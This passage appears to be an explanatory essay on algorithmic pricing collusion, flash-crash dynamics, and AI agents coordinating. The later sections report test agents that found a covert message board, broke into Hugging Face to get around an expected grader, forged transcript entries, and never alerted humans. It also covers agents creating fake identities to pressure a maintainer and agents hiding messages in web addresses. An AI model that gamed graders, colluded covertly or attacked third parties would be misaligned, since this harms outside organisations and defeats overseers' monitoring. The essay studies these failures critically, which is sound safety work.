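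In the largest American case, the sellers shared software. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, tenants sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers, as Strupp (2026) recounts in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. They alleged that the software helped landlords collude to raise rents. The alleged arrangement is called hub-and-spoke because the landlords all deal with one company in the middle and needn't speak to one another.

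In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth almost $360 million. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the companies deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their business practices, and the court never decided who was right. The case therefore set no precedent on whether sharing a pricing program amounts to an agreement.

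Government cases have also ended in settlements. The landlord LivCor agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. The property manager Willow Bridge settled a month later, as Law360's *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims* reported. The Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, from November 2025, would stop the software from using competitors' private information to calculate a rent, and would allow it to train on private information only if it was at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues' experiments give some support to restricting data, since prices rose by only 7% when one agent knew less than the other about past prices. But those agents had unequal information, whereas a general ban would deny the same information to all landlords. A ban also wouldn't affect petrol stations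 or online shops, whose prices are public.

State legislators have gone somewhat further. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It forbids using such a method as part of a conspiracy or pressuring others to adopt its prices, and it makes lawsuits easier to start. New York passed a narrower law in October 2025 against software that collects information from several landlords and recommends rents to them. A landlord can break that law by knowingly or recklessly following the recommendations, even without an agreement with another landlord.

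Neither law clearly covers two sellers whose separate software never communicates. The New York law applies only to programs that gather landlords' information, and the main California ban still requires a conspiracy. Two shops that give their own instructions to the same language model would be a harder case in California. A court would have to decide whether they were using a common pricing method or had just bought the same general-purpose tool.

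European law also requires some contact between firms, although it can be looser than a formal agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee, so a firm can't escape liability for an illegal arrangement by blaming its software. But programs that only watch public prices may never form such an arrangement. Clark and Ershov describe earlier proposals to go further. In 2018 Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested that, if evidence of harm grew, firms caught in illegal conduct might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that the law might need to change if programs turned out to coordinate on their own.

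Authorities could examine the pricing rule itself. They have concentrated on communication partly because they can't read a manager's private plans, whereas a conventional program's rule is written in its code. That argument is weaker for language models, since nobody can yet read a pricing strategy from a model's internal workings. Clark and Ershov also suggest testing a pricing program in a simulated market by cutting a rival's price and watching the response, which would work for a language model too. It is hard to decide which responses are bad, because a program that immediately matches every price cut might be enforcing a cartel or competing hard. A ban on matching would also stop a shop from offering its customers a lower price.

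## Financial trading, where both hazards occur

Financial markets can fail in the same ways as both roads and shops. Investors need traders to compete, because competition brings prices close to what assets are worth. They also need enough traders ready to buy at the same moment, because otherwise one large sale can make a price collapse. The economist Winston Wei Dou told Fortune (2025) that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and similar regulators have to protect both stability and competition.

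### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, traced the fall to the E-mini, a contract that is a bet on the S&P 500 share index. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time, and E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the regulators' account and adds an analysis of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before.

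At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It left the sale to a program, which was set to sell 9% as many contracts each minute as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

A rule like this is meant to slow the selling when few people are trading. But volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to one another. Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If short-term traders then resell contracts to one another until volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the program sells 1,800, although no more investors want to buy than before.

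Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, who use programs to trade many times a second and try to hold very little. They soon began selling what they had bought, often to each other. The regulators found that in 14 seconds just before the price reached its lowest point, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

By 2:45 the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. If the program kept to its 9% target, the market was trading about 30,000 contracts a minute, five times the average of the previous three days. Yet at 2:45:28 offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

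At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

### Why the buyers disappeared

This could happen without the fast traders malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 very active accounts that normally bought and sold all day without holding much, and found no significant change in how their holdings moved with prices during the fall. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or 6,000 when slower traders of the same kind are included. Long-term investors were trying to sell about 34,000 more contracts than other long-term investors would buy.

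Shortly before the pause, the 16 accounts quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further. They were also unusually good at selling just before the price fell. In the three days before the crash, they did about a third of the selling to buyers who already had offers in the market, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before a price drop and 15% just after one. Their speed let them sell to slower traders who had not yet withdrawn their offers to buy. They behaved similarly on the day of the crash.

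Most of the surplus contracts went to traders who could hold more of them, probably because they were selling shares at the same time to offset the risk. That helped the E-mini market but spread the selling to the stock market.

The size of the sale doesn't fully explain the crash. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the fund company Waddell & Reed replied that its sale was about 1% of the day's volume and that the market would normally absorb it easily. But the sale took less than 20 minutes on a day when traders were already nervous, and the buyers who could have absorbed it were not all in the market at the same time.

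Suppose there is a surplus of 34,000 contracts for sale, and ten firms could each hold 4,000 for an hour. If nine of them buy, they can absorb the surplus, the price recovers, and they all make money. If only two buy, the selling continues and both lose money. A firm that doubts the others will buy should therefore wait, even if it thinks the price is already too low. The firms are rivals, so this isn't miscoordination in the strict sense, but they would all do better by buying together.

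The pause made it easier for them to do so. For five seconds traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. It then reopened with an auction, which collects the waiting orders and sets a single starting price. A firm no longer had to buy first and hope that others would follow. The pause also briefly stopped the trading that was driving up the fund's rate of sale.

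We can't be sure from one crash that the pause caused the recovery. But the regulators reported that one firm, whose trades match the fund's, kept selling, without buying, until 2:51, when the price was already rising. The price therefore recovered because buyers returned, not because the large seller had finished.

Stopping trade in shares is harder, because the same share trades on several exchanges. If only one exchange stops, sellers can go to another, so the exchanges had to coordinate with one another before they could help traders coordinate. Later that month, according to the SEC, the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator proposed pausing trading in any S&P 500 share across the whole market for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% in five minutes.

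### Programs that learn to hold back

The ten firms could also try to solve the problem by agreeing on how much to buy and at what price. But the same agreement would be useful to the firms on an ordinary day, when investors need them to compete.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies traders who profit from knowing more than others. Suppose an asset normally worth $100 will pay out $112 at the end of the day, and only two speculators know this. Each unit they buy raises the price by $1, which reveals some of what they know and makes the next unit less profitable.

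| Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 each | $108 | $16 each |
| 3 each | $106 | $18 each |
| 4 by one, 3 by the other | $107 | $20 and $15 |

If both speculators buy 3 units, each earns more than if both buy 4. But either can earn even more by buying 4 while the other buys 3, so they face the same temptation as the two kettle shops. When both buy only 3, they hurt the people who sell to them at $106 instead of $108, and anyone who relies on the price to learn what the asset is worth.

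The full model adds three other kinds of participant. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Other traders ignore news and buy more when the price is below its long-run average. A market maker sees only the total orders from the speculators and the noise traders, so it can't tell which orders come from someone who knows the asset's value. It sets a price that balances staying close to that value with not having to hold too much of the asset.

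Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, the same simple type that Calvano's team used for shops. Each program received the asset's current value, previous value and previous price. The programs could not communicate, and each was set to maximize only its own profit. In the main experiments, which used two programs, both learned to trade less aggressively in calm and noisy markets, but for a different reason in each type of market.

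In calm markets with many investors who ignored news, the programs learned to punish. They held back as long as the price moved about as much as restrained trading would move it, but when it moved further, they traded aggressively for about two rounds before holding back again. They earned about 10% more than they would have by competing, which was about three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make.

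Two tests give strong evidence of punishment. The first added a sudden order from the random traders to push the price. An order equal to 0.25% of a program's usual trade had no effect, but one of 2.5% or more set off aggressive trading, and much larger orders set off about the same amount. Neither program had cheated, so they were responding to the price alone. In the second test, the programs were trained without being able to see the previous price, and the extra profit disappeared.

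In noisy markets, the programs held back because they had drawn the wrong lesson from bad luck. Suppose a large order earns $16 on average, but random trading can add or subtract $100. A program that loses $84 on its first try will avoid large orders and may never discover its mistake. One that makes $116 will try again, and further results will correct its estimate. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. Because luck affects the results of large orders most, the programs learn to avoid them.

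When the researchers forced one program to trade more in a noisy market, it made money at the other's expense, but the other did not respond. By the test for telling coordination from acting alike, the programs were acting alike. They make the same mistake because they learn in the same way, and it happens to benefit them both. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and acknowledge that Calvano's team might not count it as collusion.

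In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to calling either mechanism collusion, since the word normally means a secret agreement and these programs have no agreement or intent. The objection is fair in the noisy case but weaker in the calm one, where each program's restraint depends on how the others will react.

### What investors lose

Besides raising the speculators' profit, smaller orders make prices less informative. Dou and colleagues measure how informative a price is by the variance of informed orders relative to that of random orders. If two speculators cut every order by a quarter, as in the example, the variance of their orders falls by 44%, while their profit rises by only an eighth. A pension fund or a company deciding whether to invest would then have a much less reliable price to go by, even if it never traded with either speculator.

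The simulations confirm the direction of this effect. Under both mechanisms, more collusion made prices less informative, left them further from the asset's true value and made it harder to trade without moving prices. Calm markets became more competitive as the number of speculators rose beyond four.

The mechanisms need different remedies. Hiding past prices would stop the learned punishment, but investors also need those prices. As with shops, better learning should reduce the shared mistake but could make punishment more effective.

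The programs in these experiments needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second, that would take about eight months to 1,600 years. Such long training is less of an obstacle here than it was for shops because, as Dou and colleagues note, hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. But the model assumes that every speculator knows the asset's value perfectly, and the results don't show that any real trading firm's programs have learned to collude.

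### When many firms use the same model

Similar programs could also make a crash worse. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to hold similar positions and act alike in a crisis, which would amplify the shock. The committee did not report that this had already happened.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* offers some evidence on a related question, though from a simulated town rather than a financial market. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a copy of the lakeside district of Pokhara, a tourist town in Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and could own businesses. Owners could change prices and pay wages. In 73 of the 91 runs, all the agents used the same model, Qwen3.8-27B.

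The researchers compared runs with few tourists and runs in which tourists arrived 12 times as often. Each run covered two simulated weeks.

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Wages paid (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items whose price changed | 0.27% | 0.32% | No significant difference |

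In a real town, a rush of tourists would probably raise restaurant prices, and owners would offer higher wages to attract staff. Here wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and the businesses kept the extra money.

These figures are better evidence that the owners were passive than that they agreed to hold down pay. In a typical run, only about 18 of the agents' roughly 28,000 actions set a price. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the town's design also made prices slow to change, and they did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have helped. Passivity still harms the agents who work there in much the same way as collusion would.

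The choice of model mattered more than the agents' memory. Removing their memory tools had no detectable effect on the town's economy, although only six pairs of runs tested this. Replacing Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome in the comparison and lowered the median agent's wealth by 23%. Part of this may be because gpt-oss-20b's economic actions failed about twice as often. When everyone in a market uses one model, that model's tendencies and errors can affect the whole market. A trading firm that tests its own program alone would miss this effect.

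### What a trader can do and what an exchange must do

Trading on one's own estimate of what an asset is worth, and ignoring what other traders are doing, seems to guard against both dangers. Speculators who did this would have no reason to hold back for one another's benefit. In a crash, they would buy once the price fell below their estimates.

The rule works better against collusion than against a crash. A trader that sees a sudden fall can't easily tell whether somebody has bad news or is just selling in a hurry. Even a trader that is sure the price has fallen too far has limited money and may run out before the price recovers, so it has to consider whether others will buy too. A stricter rule requiring every trader to buy during a fall would cause them losses whenever the bad news was real.

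Exchanges can help by using a pause and an auction to coordinate the timing of trades, while each trader still chooses its own price and quantity. Traders don't need to discuss their plans, so this does little to help them form a cartel. But a pause can't create buyers if nobody wants the asset, and traders who expect a long pause may rush to sell before it starts.

Clearing houses remove another reason to stay out of the market by guaranteeing trades, so that neither the buyer nor the seller has to worry about whether the other can pay. They collect deposits to cover possible losses, but if they suddenly demand larger deposits during a crash, some traders may have to sell to raise the money.

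Preventing collusion requires information that traders don't have. E-mini traders see prices and quantities but not names, while the exchange's records identify the account behind each trade. Kirilenko and colleagues used these records to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. A regulator could use similar records to look for firms that all trade more aggressively after an unusual price movement and then return to restraint together. That pattern would justify a closer look but would not prove punishment, because the firms might all have been reacting to the same news.

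The shared mistake would be harder to find, because the programs don't react to one another. A regulator would probably have to run a firm's program in a simulated market and check whether it passed up profitable trades.

A trading agent can therefore follow the same rule in both situations by obeying the exchange's pauses and otherwise deciding for itself. But that rule protects investors only if the exchange pauses trading when needed and somebody checks that the agents are deciding separately.

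## The OpenAI test agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A score shows what one agent can do only if that agent worked alone, and OpenAI meant each to work without contact with the others or the internet. But about 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

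Two accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another notes during training | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes |
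| 27 June | Used a message board during ExploitGym | Staff investigated an alarm but let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the system that held the board | OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests |
| 8–9 July | Opened new boards and began to share out work | – |
| 10 July | Found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed online | – |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | – |
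| 12–13 July | Many stopped at once, for unknown reasons | Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| 16–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |

### How the agents found one another

The agents that went looking for help usually had a task they couldn't do. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some agents also had enough budget to keep working for days, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to explore their surroundings.

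The agents all installed software from the same store, where they could see traces of what others had fetched. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 decided that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in the store. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent wrote on finding the messages, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

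Erasing the earlier board had barely slowed the agents. The first ones in METR's records started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were writing to one another again, hours before PHASEONE10841 opened what became the main board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies that reason alike tend to look in the same places, which makes it easier for them to meet. They also understood one another's cryptic messages at once. METR suggests this may be because similar models on similar tasks already shared so much context. Being alike didn't help in the lamp game, where nothing settled what the lamp meant, but these agents could communicate in words.

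The research model also had some practice. OpenAI had trained it partly for teamwork, and during weeks when an earlier board was open.

### Who did what

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't use this method because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check how they got the flag. Most of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around the check they expected. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flag alone would have earned full marks.

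About ten hours after the main board opened, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the second agent began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that began with this agent, often through other agents that had passed on part of a job.

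PHASEONE10841 had made this agent its successor, but no human had put it in charge of the others. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, even an official chief executive made little difference. One possible reason for the contrast is that the agents on the board shared one goal, a cheat that would work on every task, and could easily recognise progress towards it.

The agents also made up rules for sharing things. A file could have an owner, and any agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop a planned step. In one case, a shared file vanished while its owner wasn't answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and put the copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules only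 in form. One proposed a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes.

Some experiments could end the run of the agent that tried them. Coordinators sent recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents with little budget left, and the recruiters could be pushy. When one agent promised to take part and then tried to put it off by two hours, another told it that the result would save hundreds of agents and asked it to "please honor commit". The first agent apparently decided to go ahead. In the fishery that was too small for five, groups of agents rarely voted to expel a member by name, but on the board agents asked one another by name to give up their runs, and several did.

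This was less selfless than it looks, because many of the volunteers thought the grader would reject them anyway for having already seen the flag. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational", one reasoned. But agents also gave away discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and METR noticed no agent leaving the shared work to others so it could focus on its own task. By contrast, in the experiment where ten copies needed one another's information, OpenAI's o3 had withheld it even though it had nothing to lose by sharing.

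### Why they joined the attack

Early on 11 July, one agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data. About eleven and a half hours later, another agent ran its own commands on the company's systems and became one of the attack's main coordinators. The agents split the work into what they called lanes. According to OpenAI, they eventually ran commands in 41 places in Hugging Face's systems, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code.

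METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% of them joined the attack. METR also had an AI system sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted to learn about the grader or get access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 referred to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 to helping other agents.

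OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions. According to METR's analysis, about 60% of the agents were mainly after the grader, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she too had expected to find agents stealing answers when she joined the investigation. The difference in motive helps explain why the attack grew. An agent that only wants its own answer can stop once it has it, while an agent looking for a cheat that works for everyone has a reason to continue and to recruit others.

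The agents often recognised that they were doing something they weren't supposed to. One noted that the attack was outside its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." People make the same excuse, and it becomes more persuasive each time someone accepts it. The number of others a joining agent could point to grew from a few early on 11 July to hundreds that afternoon.

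A few agents held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another had access to somebody's email account and considered emailing a researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, a second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. Agents could therefore use the board to spread restraint as well as exploits, although this exchange concerned only one email during a break-in that almost every agent on the board had joined.

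### No warning to a human

METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and reasoned, for any agent that thought of alerting a person. It found between three and six, none of which is known to have alerted anyone.

One agent wondered whether to report some exposed credentials and decided that this wasn't its task. Another saw signs of a serious breach and reasoned, "We can notify? No user." The test was automated and had no user to notify, but METR found no agent that then looked for a way to reach someone. Others treated the board as the authority to report to. When one agent found a private key that another had apparently exposed, it posted an urgent call for containment there.

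The agents could have checked whether they had permission. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw, which clearly ruled out attacking another company. It was less obvious whether they were allowed to use the board, but one agent noticed that its task did not tell it to help the others and considered the board risky for that reason.

A warning might not have been enough. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had already traced an alarm to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handle incidents did not see the significance of the messages at the time. But a warning on 10 July that agents had working logins for a named company would have been harder to dismiss. As it was, Hugging Face had shut the agents out a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

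### What coordination added

METR believes the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For example, an agent stops running soon after it submits its answer, so it can't study how the grader treats that answer, but agents still on the board can. METR also points out that the agents never found the general cheat they were after, and that some of their coordination may have distracted them. Nobody has run the same agents without a board for comparison.

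Individual agents made the main discoveries, and the board let others build on them. Sharing matters most when a job has several steps. Suppose a break-in takes *k* discoveries in order, and each of *n* agents has a chance *p* of making any one of them. If the agents work separately, one agent has to make all *k* discoveries, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*. If they share every discovery, only one agent has to succeed at each step, and the chance is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)^*k*. The table shows the result for 100 agents with a 5% chance at each step.

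| Steps needed | Agents work separately | Agents share discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 22% | 98.8% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

Sharing doesn't change the chance that some agent succeeds when a break-in takes one step, but when it takes three, sharing turns a very unlikely break-in into a nearly certain one. The calculation overstates both groups' chances because it assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, whereas copies of one model often try the same things.

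Anthropic made a similar comparison on harmless work. It gave 45 copies of Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs and review one another's findings. In a separate run, agents worked independently, and each searched the part of the code Anthropic assigned it.

| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
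| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

The coordinating agents appear three times as efficient partly because about half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. If we divide all 27 million tokens among only the flaws in the core code, the coordinating agents used about 200,000 tokens per flaw. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on that code. Both methods found the same 12 flaws, which leaves nine that the independent agents found and the larger group missed.

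Finding a flaw is close to a one-step job, and Anthropic notes that the agents in the bug-finding experiment did not depend on one another's work. The coordinating agents did specialise and build tools, but they could also search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done about as well. The attack on Hugging Face had several steps, and the later steps used logins and methods that other agents had posted. Coordination probably helped the attack much more than it helped the search for flaws, though the bug-finding experiment can't show how much.

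Mistakes also spread through the board. PHASEONE10841 passed on its belief in a strict grader to its successor, which then organised hundreds of agents around that belief. Agents warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case the grader noticed. An agent working alone could have made the same mistake after reading the same paper, but it might have given up and submitted the flag, which would have worked.

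Discussion often fails to correct errors even when somebody in the group has the right information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the decisive facts were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

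### How far to trust the findings

OpenAI tested these agents without many of the protections it gives its products. The filters that normally block dangerous hacking were off, and the company wasn't routinely monitoring the agents' reasoning in tests like this. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its usual product software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both claims come from OpenAI's own work, done with hindsight.

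The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. It is better evidence about tests, because companies deliberately measure their strongest models with protections off. Removing a filter doesn't explain why an agent would attack Hugging Face when no person had asked it to.

METR's team had six days at OpenAI, over three visits, to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, with about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators couldn't run the research model that had led the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI also chose which dates they could examine and removed some details as trade secrets, though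 METR says any important cuts are marked.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. Those METR noticed were all small and obvious tests, but it can't rule out better forgeries that it missed. The number of agents on the board is fairly reliable, because METR could trace almost every message it sampled to an agent in its records. The figures for the agents' motives are much less reliable, because they depend on an AI system's interpretation of other systems' reasoning.

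Cotra judges that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she imagines starting inside an AI company. She bases this on how many agents were involved and how ambitious and cooperative they were. The scale has no other fixed points, so it is hard to know what halfway means. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and she acknowledges that they made little effort to hide from people.

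### When the overseer is also an AI

METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an attack in which other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. METR noticed no deliberate lies but isn't confident it would have caught them. It found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and given it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewing the case concluded that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

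Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, did most of the transcript analysis. He half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and concluded that there are no good methods yet for understanding or overseeing what large groups of AI agents are doing.

People increasingly use AI to check AI because there is too much for them to read. Anthropic's bug-hunting agents reviewed one another, and a separate agent made the final decision. OpenAI sells a coding tool in which a second model can review risky steps before the first one takes them. All of this assumes that the checker won't side with the system it is checking.

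Suppose three AI checkers each miss 20% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same action only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they are copies that miss the same actions, all three miss an action 20% of the time, and the second and third checkers add nothing. If they side with the agent, they let every harmful action through.

When OpenAI ran its reviewing model on records from the incident, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions. Encouragingly, this suggests that a model will report another model's misconduct when that is its job. But the reviewer only read the records afterwards, so it hadn't spent days on the board, and no agent had tried to win it over.

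### Why silence held

In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler argued against the idea that very capable AI systems would naturally band together against people. He considered collusion among many systems fragile because it fails if even one breaks ranks. It gets harder when there are more systems, when their knowledge and goals differ more, and when they have fewer chances to communicate and build trust. Developers control many of these conditions, so they could use some AI systems to check others.

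The OpenAI agents seem at first to prove him wrong. Apparently, none of the 1,200 agents warned a human. If each had independently had just a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was about six in a million (0.99 to the power of 1,200).

But the agents' decisions were not independent, because nearly all of the agents were copies of one model in much the same situation. Their silence was more like one decision repeated 1,200 times than 1,200 separate decisions. They could also write to one another freely and build on work that outlasted any single agent, and nobody had given them a reason to report the others. Drexler's argument predicts that collusion would be fairly easy under those conditions. The incident shows that adding more copies of a model provides little protection against collusion.

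It also exposes two difficulties in applying Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile. First, GPT-5.6 Sol was a different model from the one that led the attack, yet no copy of it is known to have raised the alarm either. Two models from one company may be too alike to count as diverse. Second, the argument depends on dissenters speaking up, but the agent that recognised the attack as malicious just let the others continue. A dissenter threatens collusion only if it has somewhere to report and a reason to do it.

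A second incident in the same month involved another company's model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents' hacking ability with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI knows of no real harm, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute had not expected behaviour this severe.

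Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes a case in which agents tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. When several people support a change, a maintainer takes their agreement as evidence because each seems to have judged the code separately. One agent with several accounts can fake that evidence without colluding with any other agent.

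The UK case suggests that mixing models from different companies is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, if those models misbehave in similar ways under similar conditions. It doesn't show that models from rival companies would collude. METR cites the case as a sign that improvised message boards aren't unique to OpenAI's agents.

*Colosseum* (2026) tested collusion in more controlled experiments. It gave groups of language models a shared task, opened a secret channel between some of them, and measured how much the group's result suffered. Most of the models showed some tendency to collude, but they often planned it in their messages and then chose actions that did little or no damage to the shared task. An overseer who read only the messages would have overestimated the harm. By contrast, the plans on OpenAI's board led to real break-ins, and no overseer was reading the messages.

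## What training for teamwork and for competition has produced

Developers can change how agents treat one another by changing what training rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts. A model can also pick up habits that nobody meant to reward, if those habits helped it score well.

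### Working under a lead agent

OpenAI trains its most advanced models to use a collaboration tool to split up large jobs. The tool lets an agent launch a few subagents, give each one part of the task and exchange messages with them. The company turns the tool on for only some training tasks. In most of the others, agents are supposed to work alone.

Suppose a lead agent has 400 invoices to check and gives 100 to each of four subagents. The team finishes sooner if each subagent starts at once instead of first asking who authorised the job. If every lead in training has real authority, the subagents never receive an instruction they should refuse, so training can reward obedience to any agent that sounds in charge.

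After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the reasoning its models had written during training and found rare cases of agents without the collaboration tool creating their own channel. Typically, one agent saved a note in a shared system as a memory aid, and another found it and realised it could use the same system to collaborate. In an invented but typical example from OpenAI, an agent hides a message in a web address, offering its answer to question 12 and asking for the answer to question 19. The company believes this behaviour came from practice with the collaboration tool, because working with other agents helps there.

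OpenAI also measured the rate of unauthorised communication during one training run for the model that led the attack. The overall rate stayed roughly flat, but more serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply.

This is weak evidence that teamwork training was the cause. A model without such training might also learn to look for other agents, because they can help with tasks it can't do alone. In May, for example, an agent that couldn't reach a protein database it needed left a note asking others to upload the file. OpenAI's figures compare earlier and later points in a single run. To separate the two explanations, it would have to train a second model on the same tasks without the tool. The account also relies on OpenAI's review of its own records, because the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research (2026) did not cover the earlier incidents in training.

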